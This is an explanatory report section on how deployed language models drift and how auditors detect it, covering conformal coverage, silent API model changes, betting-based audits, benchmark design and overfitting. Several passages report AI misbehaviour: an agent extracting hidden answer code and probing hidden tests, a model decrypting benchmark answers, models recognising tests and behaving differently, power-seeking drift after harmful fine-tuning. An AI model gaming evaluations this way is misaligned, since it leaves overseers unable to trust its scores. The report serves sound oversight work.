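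*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) tests a method that adapts small models during use, without labels, on a stream of 2,000 questions that moves through four subject areas. In one case, the method cut expected calibration error by 71%, to 0.050. But without labels, a developer using the method couldn't tell whether it was still working.

### Sets of answers that should contain the right one

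A system can also express uncertainty by giving several possible answers. Suppose CodeBot lists the files that might contain a bug, and the list should include the right file 90% of the time. The developer can use labelled examples to set the cut-off for including a file, much as conformal risk control sets an alarm threshold. The share of lists that include the right answer is called coverage.

Coverage can fall sharply while accuracy changes little. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, fine-tuned five open models on sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks and kept the original cut-offs. On average, coverage fell by 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4. In the clearest case, coverage fell from 92% to 61% while accuracy changed by no more than three points. Some of the other large drops are less worrying. One small model's coverage on a language task fell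 from 87% to 34% after it trained on film reviews, but it had been right only 30% of the time on that task, about as often as guessing among the three possible answers.

Replay, which protected refusals in earlier experiments, didn't solve the problem. In the hardest sequence, mixing in 5% of the old training data cut the loss of accuracy from 8.3 to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8. New cut-offs worked much better:

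| Repair after the hardest sequence (Llama 3 8B) | Loss of coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 points |
| Cut-off from the latest task only | 12.8 points |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 points |
| One cut-off from all tasks together | 5.6 points |
| Separate cut-off for each task, from 200 examples | 1.8 points |

A shared cut-off guarantees 90% coverage only for the mixture of tasks, so it can be too loose for one task and too strict for another. Separate cut-offs avoid this problem, but the developer has to know which task each request belongs to and keep labelled examples for each task. Raising coverage also makes the lists longer and less useful.

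### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the cut-off after every outcome instead. Their method keeps a working error level $\alpha_t$, which determines how long the next list will be. A lower level means a longer list. With a target miss rate $\alpha$ and a step size $\gamma$, the rule is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

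where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the list missed the right answer and 0 if it included it. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the working level by 0.009 and each hit raises it by 0.001. Three misses in a row would take it from 0.100 to 0.073, and 27 hits would bring it back.

The rule meets its target in the long run whatever happens to the data or the model. If the working level falls below 0, the list includes every possible answer and can't miss, so the level has to rise again. If it goes above 1, the list is empty and must miss, so the level has to fall. The level therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, which is possible only if hits and misses balance out at close to the target rate. If the level starts at 10%, the share of misses after $T$ outcomes, $m_T$, satisfies

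$$|m_T - \alpha| \le \frac{1-\alpha_1+\gamma}{\gamma T} = \frac{0.9+0.01}{0.01\,T} = \frac{91}{T}.$$

The guarantee holds even if CodeBot's weights change between every two answers.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of stock volatility and of county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election. In the election test, they ordered the counties by time zone to imitate how results arrive. A fixed cut-off fell well short of 90% coverage when the results moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive rule stayed close to 90% throughout. They used a step size of 0.005. A larger step makes the rule react faster to change but also makes the length of the lists fluctuate more.

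The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. Getting the bound down to one percentage point takes 9,100 outcomes, or about 45 weeks at CodeBot's 200 labels a week. CodeBot would go through about 1,500 checkpoints in that time. The rule also assumes that each outcome arrives before the next prediction, which is unrealistic when reviewers need two weeks to confirm a fault.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream. Gibbs and Candès show that the miss rate stays near the target at individual moments if conditions change slowly, but a sudden change can cause a run of misses that later hits offset in the average. An average miss rate can also conceal poor results for one group. CodeBot could miss the right file in every C and C++ request, a tenth of the total, and still meet the 10% target exactly by finding it in all the others. Feng and colleagues' guarantee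 doesn't protect individual groups either. In their simulation, MarBLR brought the calibration index to 0.18 for a group that made up 80% of patients, but only to 0.59 for the other 20%. Letting the correction differ between the groups improved the smaller group's index to 0.50 but worsened the larger group's to 0.23.

A developer who wants a guarantee for each group has to run a separate copy of the method on each group's outcomes. CodeBot's reviewers label about 70 C and C++ answers a week, so the bound for that group would take two and a half years to fall to one point.

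## Testing whether a new version behaves differently

CodeBot's developer can rerun any checkpoint it has kept and choose which answers to label. A regulator, auditor or customer can usually only send prompts and read the replies, and may not hear about an update. They still need to know whether last spring's evaluation still applies to the current system.

Testers may want to know whether anything has changed, whether a particular behaviour has changed, or whether that behaviour has become worse, and each question needs a different test. If CodeBot starts to indent its code differently, it has changed, but its rate of insecure code may be the same. If that rate falls from 2% to 1%, the behaviour has changed for the better.

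### Early measurements of drifting chatbots

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of the numbers were. GPT-4 was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June.

Most of the drop in GPT-4's score seems to come from a change in how it responded to an instruction, rather than from getting worse at maths. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, which the June version didn't follow, and its average answer fell from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. The change still mattered to anyone whose software relied on the instruction. The score also depended on which numbers were in the test. The June version called about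 99% of them composite, so it would have scored nearly 100% on a test without primes.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, that the two versions were openly different, so comparing them doesn't show a model changing under an unchanged name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) comes closer to showing such a change. It measured how chatbots respond to a simulated user who may be slipping into delusion. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the balance had reversed, although the model's name in OpenAI's programming interface (API) was the same. The August figures came from an earlier benchmark's run, and the comparison used only 14 prompts. But ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both runs, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the reversal.

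Testing on only two dates may also miss changes. In *ChatLog* (2023), ChatGPT's score for recognising emotions in text rose from 24.9% in June to 28.9% in July, then fell to 25.1% in September. Someone who tested only in June and September would have seen almost no change.

### Detecting silent changes

A provider can change a model's weights, prompts, filters or hardware and keep its name, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out. Over two months, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 "system fingerprints" from six model names. These are codes that OpenAI attaches to some answers to identify the configuration that produced them. Even the most stable name, a dated version that customers might expect to stay fixed, had 37 different fingerprints. A new fingerprint doesn't prove that the model's behaviour has changed, so outsiders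 have to test the model's answers to find out.

The cheapest test uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the letter "x" several times, ask for one token of output each time, and average each candidate token's log probability. They repeat this later and compute the average gap over all $n$ tokens:

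$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\bar a_i - \bar a'_i\big|,$$

where $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a'_i$ are the earlier and later averages for token $i$. Log probabilities vary a little even between identical requests, so the test needs a way to tell a real change from noise. It pools the two sets of answers, splits them at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives a gap at least as large as $S$. An arbitrary prompt works because most changes to a model affect all its weights. The method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning.

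Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.) *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the model's output, not log probabilities. The test uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. With the randomness setting at zero, the model should always pick the top token, but tiny numerical differences between requests can put either one on top, so both appear across repeated requests. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, and one token stops appearing. An unchanged model would still give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, so the method samples five prompts three times each and averages the results.

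The table compares these methods with two older ones. The last column shows AUROC for detecting small, deliberate changes to open models. The figures for tied tokens come from a later, larger set of changes, so the comparison is approximate.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost of hourly checks for a year | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | log probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
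| Tied tokens | output only | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| 100 algebra questions | output only | $332 | 0.88 |
| Comparing 50-token answers | output only | $146 | 0.67 |

Both new methods found apparent changes in commercial services. The log-probability method found 37 apparent changes across 189 endpoints in just over four months, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes but wouldn't give details. The tied-token method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters, which accounted for one of those changes.

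A sensitive test also picks up changes that have nothing to do with the model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that makes 800 short requests per check and adds up the evidence in a way that allows for repeated checks. When the monitor flagged one provider, the provider confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

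Providers who want to hide a change are harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognise test prompts and treat them differently, or that use a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect the second practice. It first adjusts for the provider's randomness setting, which affects every answer, and then counts the individual answers that remain improbable for the advertised model. *KBF* (2026) compares what models can recall at the edge of their knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but it needs access to the official service as a reference.

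Ristea and Mavroudis suggest a stronger safeguard, in which secure hardware signs a record of the exact weights and settings behind each answer. The provider would have to install it, and nobody has built the infrastructure for it at commercial scale. For CodeBot, the record would change every five hours, and a sensitive enough test would also keep flagging changes. Its auditors already know that it has changed, so they need to test specific behaviours.

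### Betting on a change in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test for a change in one behaviour by betting on it:

1. The auditor sends the same prompt to the old and the new version. An automatic scorer gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. Call the old version's score $b$ and the new version's $b'$.
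2. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on scores from earlier prompts, places a bet on how the two scores will differ.
3. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each prompt by

$$1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b').$$

4. If wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the allowed error rate, the auditor rejects the assumption that nothing has changed.

If the behaviour hasn't changed, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ are equal on average. The multiplier then averages 1, and no betting strategy has a positive expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance of wealth ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. At a 5% error rate, the auditor needs a wealth of 20 to conclude that the behaviour has changed. If it has changed and wealth grows by 2% per prompt, this takes about 151 prompts, because $1.02^{151} \approx 20$. As with a confidence sequence, the auditor can check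 the wealth after every prompt and stop at any time.

The network can use any difference it learns to recognise, even one that doesn't change the average score. For example, a test of the average could miss an update that makes more of CodeBot's answers either completely harmless or very dangerous. The auditor needs answers from the old version for comparison. Outsiders often can't query that version after an update, so they should save a few thousand of its answers during the original evaluation.

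Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) on unsafe answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, they detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, false positives stayed below 5%. They ran only 24 such tests per model, so one false positive would make the rate 4.2%, and the true rate is uncertain.

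The test can detect only what the scorer measures, and nobody yet has a reliable scorer for some serious behaviours, such as deception. The test also isn't designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

### Allowing for small changes

An auditor may not care about very small changes. To ignore them, Richter and colleagues divide the multiplier by $e^\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. They measure the distance between the versions as the largest average value of $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any allowed network could achieve. If that distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the average multiplier is at most

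$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{e^{\varepsilon}} \le 1,$$

so the limit on false positives still holds.

The auditor can choose $\varepsilon$ by measuring a difference that everyone accepts. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings, which control the randomness and length of its answers, gave a distance of 0.0038. With that tolerance, wealth that would have grown by 2% per prompt grows by about 1.6%, and reaching 20 takes about 187 prompts instead of 151. With a tolerance of 0.02, the wealth would never be expected to reach 20.

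Richter and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five versions became more toxic, and at a low tolerance the test detected all five in every run. One became more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

The estimated distance depends on how much data the network has learned from. For two of the altered checkpoints, the estimate was still rising when the researchers ran out of prompts. A tolerance estimated from a few hundred answers can therefore be too strict for a test that uses many thousands. The auditor should use similar amounts of data to estimate the tolerance and to run the test.

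### Whether the behaviour has become worse

A change that the test detects can be an improvement. Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3's translations with those of Aya 23, a model built for many languages. They set the tolerance to the difference made by adding examples to the prompt. The test detected a large improvement in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. A similar test with larger models detected no change in up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average score was again much higher, at 0.123 against 0.079. Adding examples had improved the larger Llama model almost as much, so the tolerance was wide enough to cover the difference.

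A simpler bet can test directly for deterioration. Let $b$ and $b'$ now be the old and new versions' losses on the same prompt, and multiply wealth by

$$1 + \lambda(b' - b),$$

with a fixed stake $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the new version is no worse on average, this multiplier averages at most 1, so the same threshold of 20 applies. With a stake of one third, wealth rises by a third when only the new version writes insecure code, and falls by a third when only the old version does. Suppose CodeBot's risk has doubled from 2% to 4%, and the two versions' failures are independent. Wealth then grows by about 0.35% per prompt and takes about 860 prompts to reach 20. An improvement would make it shrink.

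The result can also depend on the model's settings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that was subtly harmful. He then measured how often each copy turned down chances to gain more resources, access or influence than its task needed. The table shows the change in that rate, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice. The last column shows the change in a measure of the model's internal activity related to power-seeking, as a share of the change in the copy trained only on harmful advice.

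| Harmful share of training data | Answers with reasoning on | Answers with reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

A model trained on 75% harmful advice looked almost the same as one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but was 30 points worse when reasoning was off. Companies sometimes shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so an auditor should test both settings where the interface allows it.

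### Looking for the mechanisms behind refusals

An evaluator with access to the weights can also examine the model's internal mechanisms. In his article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez proposes finding the mechanisms that make a model refuse harmful requests, then checking after each update whether they are still there. If refusals depended on 50 identifiable features, checking those features could take much less work than testing thousands of prompts. It might also reveal damage before the model's answers change. But Barez acknowledges that this is still a proposal. Current methods describe the mechanisms of a fixed model, and researchers have no mature way to follow them through training.

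Researchers can already take a cruder measurement by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that separates answers showing a trait, such as power-seeking, from answers that don't, and measuring how far an update moves the model along it. Kaplan used a method of this kind, developed by Nghiem and colleagues, for the internal readings in the table. In Nghiem and colleagues' own tests, the method distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, even on kinds of data they had not used to build it.

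The evidence for early warning is mixed. In Kaplan's experiment, the internal reading rose well before the answers given with reasoning changed. But turning off reasoning, which doesn't require access to the weights, revealed the same problem. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor detected drift at about the same point in training as tests of the model's answers did.

Harmless training also shifts internal readings. Training on correct medical advice moved Kaplan's power-seeking reading about twice as far as the further shift that harmful advice added, but didn't make the model's answers less aligned. Readings from two training runs that differed only in their random starting point could also differ by up to about 20% of the full shift. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found with Mistral that a big internal shift can accompany better safety. A developer who blocked every update that moved such a direction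 would therefore reject some good ones. For now, a large movement is better used as a reason to run more behavioural tests on that update.

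## Building and reading an online benchmark

An online benchmark is a set of test items that evaluators run repeatedly on the current version of a system, usually adding new items over time. CodeBot's reviewers already label 200 live answers a week, but that sample is too small to study rare dangers well. If one request in 10,000 asks for malware, the sample will include about one such request a year, while evaluators can include 500 of them in a benchmark and test every version on them. Benchmark items are also easier to score, because each can come with a known answer or a script that tests the code. And if the items stay the same, a lower score in June than in January can't be due to a change in what users ask for.

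### Choosing the items and fixing the test

Anchor items stay unchanged between rounds so that evaluators can compare scores from different dates. Suppose CodeBot's benchmark has 500 anchor items, all programming tasks with automatic checks, and the release checkpoint solves 80%. The developer should rerun the release checkpoint from time to time. Its weights haven't changed, so if its score moves by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed, such as the judge or a software library that the tasks use.

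Anchor items gradually stop resembling what users ask for, and their answers may leak, so the benchmark also needs fresh items. LiveBench, a benchmark covering six areas including maths, coding and data analysis, replaces all its questions every six months and delays publishing the newest ones, according to UK Government BEIS's *LiveBench*, a guide to running the benchmark. Its developers originally called it "contamination-free" but changed this to "contamination-limited" in the subtitle of the conference paper, *LiveBench*.

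LiveCodeBench uses dated problems from programming contests, so evaluators can limit a test to problems published after a model's training ended, as systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench* explains. CodeBot's training never ends, and its newest data may be only a few hours old, so hardly any published problem is certain to be new to it. Its developer would have to write new problems or build them from CodeBot's own failures. OpenAI built tests from real incidents after a long-running agent misbehaved in internal use, and found that improving on such tests led to safer behaviour in production.

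Some items should stay private until evaluators need them. The industry consortium MLCommons does this with AILuminate, a safety benchmark that launched with 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. During 2026, MLCommons has been building a system that retires a prompt when results show it is no longer informative, for example because it no longer separates safer models from less safe ones. The system then requests new prompts for any category that has too few left. BenchRisk, an independent framework, rated 26 benchmarks on how long they would stay useful. The median score was 5 out of 100 and AILuminate scored 75, though MLCommons expects AILuminate to degrade too.

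Retiring prompts that every model passes makes sense for ranking models. But a developer monitoring one system for lost refusals should keep some of these prompts, because a failure on a prompt that every earlier version passed is a clear warning.

The scoring has to stay fixed as well. LiveBench avoids AI judges by asking only questions with a verifiable answer. Safety prompts rarely have one, so AILuminate relies on judge models, and MLCommons plans to have qualified people review unclear cases. MLCommons cites an analysis in which disagreement between judges over individual items accounted for 44–61% of the variance in safety measurements.

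The software that runs the tests can also affect scores. Android Bench, a coding benchmark, moved to a new testing framework in July 2026, a month after archiving seven older models, according to its changelog (Android Developers, 2026). Running one of the archived models on both frameworks would show how much the move changed the scores. Basedash's *Our AI benchmark couldn't detect a 7 point regression* describes a stricter approach, in which the company's comparison tool stops with an error if the benchmark version, the test data or the judge differs between two runs.

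How often to run each part depends on how much it costs to run and how quickly its items stop being useful. CodeBot's developer could run the anchor items on every checkpoint, 200 fresh items once a week, and the private reserve every three months or when another score looks suspicious. With 34 checkpoints a week, the anchor scores need the same protection against repeated checking as the monitors described earlier.

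### Putting old and new items on one scale

Suppose CodeBot's current version solves 70% of the fresh items, and the release checkpoint solved 80% of the anchor items. CodeBot may have got worse, or the fresh items may be harder. If the developer still has the release checkpoint, the easiest way to find out is to run it on the fresh items. An outside evaluator who can't do that can use the anchor items to estimate the difference in difficulty.

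Item response theory, which school examiners use and MLCommons is adopting, provides a scale for this. In its simplest form, a system with ability $\theta$ solves an item of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$\Pr(\text{solved}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta - b = \ln\frac{\Pr(\text{solved})}{1-\Pr(\text{solved})}.$$

Suppose the current version solves 84% of the anchor items and 70% of the fresh ones, and that the items within each group are equally difficult. Then $\theta - b$ is 1.66 for the anchor items and 0.85 for the fresh ones. The ability is the same for both groups, so the fresh items are harder by 0.81. CodeBot has improved from 80% to 84% on the original scale. If a later version solves 75% of the same fresh items, its $\theta - b$ is 1.10 on those items and therefore 1.91 on the anchor items, which corresponds to a score of 87%.

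The conversion is only as precise as the anchor score. With 100 anchor items, the 84% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which is larger than the improvement. The method also assumes that an update changes performance on all items in a regular way. If CodeBot gets better at Python and worse at C, a single number can't describe its ability, and each language needs its own scale.

Anchor items can also get easier or harder over time. If a new version of a library makes an old answer wrong, evaluators should drop the item from the earlier rounds as well as the latest one. If the answers to the anchor items leak, the system will do unusually well on them. The fresh items will then look harder than they are, and the converted scores will show an improvement the system hasn't made. When a benchmark replaces all its questions, as LiveBench does, the old and new sets share no items,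 so evaluators have to run the same model on both.

### Running only part of a large benchmark

A benchmark that keeps growing eventually costs too much to run in full. Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress*, built two collections of almost two million images each, which they call Lifelong Benchmarks, and a method for testing image classifiers on a small part of them. The method, Sort & Search, works like this:

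1. Using stored results from earlier models, it sorts the images from the one that most models got right to the one that fewest did.
2. It tests a new model on images spaced evenly along that order.
3. It looks for the cut-off that best separates successes from failures, and predicts that the model will get every image before the cut-off right and every image after it wrong.

For example, suppose a model's results on ten images, from easy to hard, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong. To find the cut-off, the method adds 1 for each right answer and subtracts 1 for each wrong one. The running total peaks at 4 after the sixth image, so the method predicts that the model will get the easiest 60% of the collection right.

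Testing each model on 2,048 images instead of the whole collection cut the computation from 180 GPU days to 5 GPU hours. With only 100 images, the method predicted the wrong result for 15–17% of individual images. Testing on more than about 1,000 images hardly helped, because most of the remaining error came from models that didn't follow the common order of difficulty. The method can also place a new image in that order by running a few models on it. With 64 of the 31,250 models, the error was just under 15%.

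Prabhu and colleagues measure errors image by image because a method could get a model's overall accuracy exactly right and still be wrong about 40–50% of the individual images.

With 34 checkpoints a week, CodeBot's developer would have plenty of earlier results to sort items by. But a system that forgets may fail items that all its predecessors found easy. Suppose an update makes CodeBot fail every item about one kind of security hole. These items make up 2% of the benchmark and are among the easiest, so CodeBot would now fail about two of 100 evenly spaced items. Those failures lower the running total by the same amount at every later point, so its peak stays in the same place and the predicted score doesn't change. The developer could use Sort & Search to track general ability, but should run every safety item. Prabhu and colleagues tested Sort & Search only on image classifiers, although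 they expect it to work for language models.

### How large a difference has to be

A system that can solve 80% of a large pool of tasks won't solve exactly 80% of every 500. If evaluators draw 500 new items for each run, the standard error of the difference between two runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}.$$

Two scores therefore have to differ by about 5 points, or 1.96 standard errors, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Using the same items in both runs removes the luck of the draw, and only the items whose result changed matter. If 10% of them changed, the standard error is

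$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{500}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points},$$

and a difference of about 2.8 points is enough. That would be the case if CodeBot failed 32 items it used to solve and solved 18 it used to fail.

Even with the same items, a true drop of 2.8 points would go undetected about half the time. The drop has to be about 4 points for an 80% chance of detection. Some results also change only because a model's answers vary randomly, so the developer should run one checkpoint twice to find out how many.

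Basedash's benchmark was too noisy to reveal a drop of 7 points. At a success rate of 80%, any benchmark with fewer than about 250 items is too noisy to do so if each run uses new items. Sampling noise also affects public trackers. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a tracker that tests Anthropic's coding agent every day on real software tasks. If a tracker like this ran 50 tasks a day and the agent solved half of them, each daily score would have a margin of about 14 points either way, so only averages over a week or more would be much use. This tracker always runs the latest release of Claude Code, so a change in either the model or the program around it could lower the score.

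An average over several tests can be noisier than the total number of questions suggests. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gave each of its benchmarks equal weight. In an example with two of these benchmarks, a set of 1,319 maths problems accounted for 91% of the variance in the average, even though the other set had 14,042 general questions. In 391 of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models they checked in the ranking, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better.

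### Tuning against the same items

A score also becomes less trustworthy when developers use it to make decisions. Suppose a benchmark has 500 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 100 sets of random answers and learns the score of each. They flip every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then answer each question by a majority vote of the sets. The combined answers will score about 64% on those questions and 50% on any others. Developers do a milder version of this, without intending to cheat, whenever they keep the prompts and training recipes that raise the score.

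In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence called the Ladder. The benchmark's operator reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Someone who submits random answers learns very little, because few random submissions beat the best score by that margin. The Ladder suits a competition but is useless for monitoring, because the operator would never report a decline.

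The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in the same year, does reveal declines. The developer has one set of items for tuning, and the operator has a hidden set. If the scores on the two sets roughly agree, the operator returns the tuning score, which the developer already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, the operator returns the hidden score with random noise added. The developer therefore learns little about the hidden items until overfitting starts, and the operator has to replace those items after too many noisy replies.

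ease.ml/ci, which Cedric Renggli and colleagues described in 2019, tells the developer only whether a version passed, and calculates how many items this requires. After $H$ such results there are at most $2^H$ possible histories, each of which might have led the developer to a different next version. The test set has to be large enough to cover them all. If no version's score may overstate its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$, except with a total probability of $\delta$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

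$$n = \frac{H\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the developer gets no results until the end, the versions can't depend on them, and $\ln H$ replaces $H \ln 2$. The table shows the effect on a week of CodeBot's checkpoints, with $\varepsilon$ set to two points and $\delta$ to 5%.

| Tests | Items needed |
|---|---|
| One version, once | 3,700 |
| 34 versions, with no results until the end | 8,200 |
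| 34 versions, with a pass or fail after each | 33,200 |
| 34 versions, with new items for each | 277,000 |

Reusing one large set takes much less work than writing new items for every version, but 33,200 items is still far more than most benchmarks have. The true requirement is lower because successive checkpoints give mostly the same answers, which Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for. Withholding results for a week would reduce the number of items needed by three quarters, but a developer who wants to use the benchmark to stop a bad checkpoint can't wait that long.

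### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer can also inflate a score by testing many versions once each and publishing the best result. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each would solve 80% of a large pool of tasks. On a shared set of 500 items, the highest score will be about 3.6 points too high on average if the versions' errors are independent. Related versions tend to fail on the same items, which reduces the inflation. If their scores have a correlation of 0.46, the highest is about 2.6 points too high on average, and at 0.90 it is about 1.1 points too high.

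Yang and Chen recount that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before releasing the best one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The site let a few preferred companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and publish a score only for the one they chose. In simulations, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points, enough to raise a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 64%. Part of the gain is genuine if the variants differ in quality, but experiments on the live site showed that multiple submissions can raise the highest score even when the models are identical.

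LMArena, which runs the site, replied that it invites every company to submit models, and that a company isn't treated unfairly when a competitor chooses to submit more. This answers the complaint about unequal access but not the statistical objection, because the winning variant's score would be too high even if every company had tested the same number of variants.

The simplest remedy is to score the chosen version again on items that played no part in the choice, such as those in a private reserve. Outsiders often can't do this, and they don't know how many variants a company tried. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants it would take before luck could explain a model's lead over a given rival. That number depends on how strongly the variants' scores correlate, which outsiders don't know either, so the result is a curve showing the number for each possible correlation.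 One third-placed model's lead was no longer statistically supported if the company had tried three or more variants, while another model's lead remained supported under every adjustment they showed.

### Leaked answers and shortcuts

Benchmark items and answers spread once people discuss them. Answers to BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information online, turn up in academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where a model may come across them while searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also reports cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

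An agent can find answers in the test environment, too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests.

METR warned that the model's result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to cheat. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats successfully on 15 and fails 25. Its score is 75% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 71% if the evaluators leave those 15 tasks out. An update that made the agent cheat less could lower its score under one rule and raise it under another. Evaluators should choose the rule in advance and report the cheating rate next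 to the score.

To detect leaks, evaluators can compare scores on the anchor items with scores on private items of the same age and difficulty. If CodeBot solved 80% of both at release and now solves 90% of the anchor items but 81% of the private ones, the anchor items have probably leaked. With 500 items in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The private items also need replacing after they have been used this way a few times.

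### Systems that learn from their own tests

CodeBot could learn its benchmark even if none of the items leaked. If evaluators send the items through the ordinary product, those sessions can become training data like any others. A test program that accepts correct code and rejects faulty code gives CodeBot the same signals a user would. CodeBot may also save notes on a task in its memory and find them in the next round. Its score on those items will then rise without any improvement elsewhere.

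The developer should therefore run the benchmark on a copy whose weights can't change, reset its memory after every item, and keep the test sessions out of the training data. To check that the tests haven't leaked, evaluators can include a few questions about invented facts, such as the default settings of a program that doesn't exist, and make sure the answers appear only in the test sessions. If a later version gives one of those answers, it has learned from the tests. An outside auditor can't switch off learning in someone else's product, so using each private item only once would be safest.

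Sometimes evaluators want to measure the learning itself, so learning has to stay on during the test. *Continual Learning Bench* gives a system sequences of tasks in six fields, including software engineering, database queries and forecasts of disease outbreaks. The tasks in a sequence share a structure the system can learn, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy in a game. In the first results, keeping earlier tasks in the model's context worked better than systems designed to manage memory. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, also lists the average cost of a run, since a system might learn more only because more money was spent on running it.

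A higher score on such a test isn't evidence of safety. The coding agent described earlier refused far fewer harmful requests once it had notes on what helped with its work. Running a fixed set of safety items before and after each series of tasks would show whether learning the tasks had also changed how safely the system behaves.

### Models that recognise tests

Barez worries that CodeBot might behave differently when it notices a test, and the same concern applies to many current models. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports, citing OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), that each new generation of OpenAI's models suspects more often that it is being tested. A new generation may therefore recognize a test environment that the previous one took for real. In June, Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reported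 that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real work. The tests were long tasks in which an agent had to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real work. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

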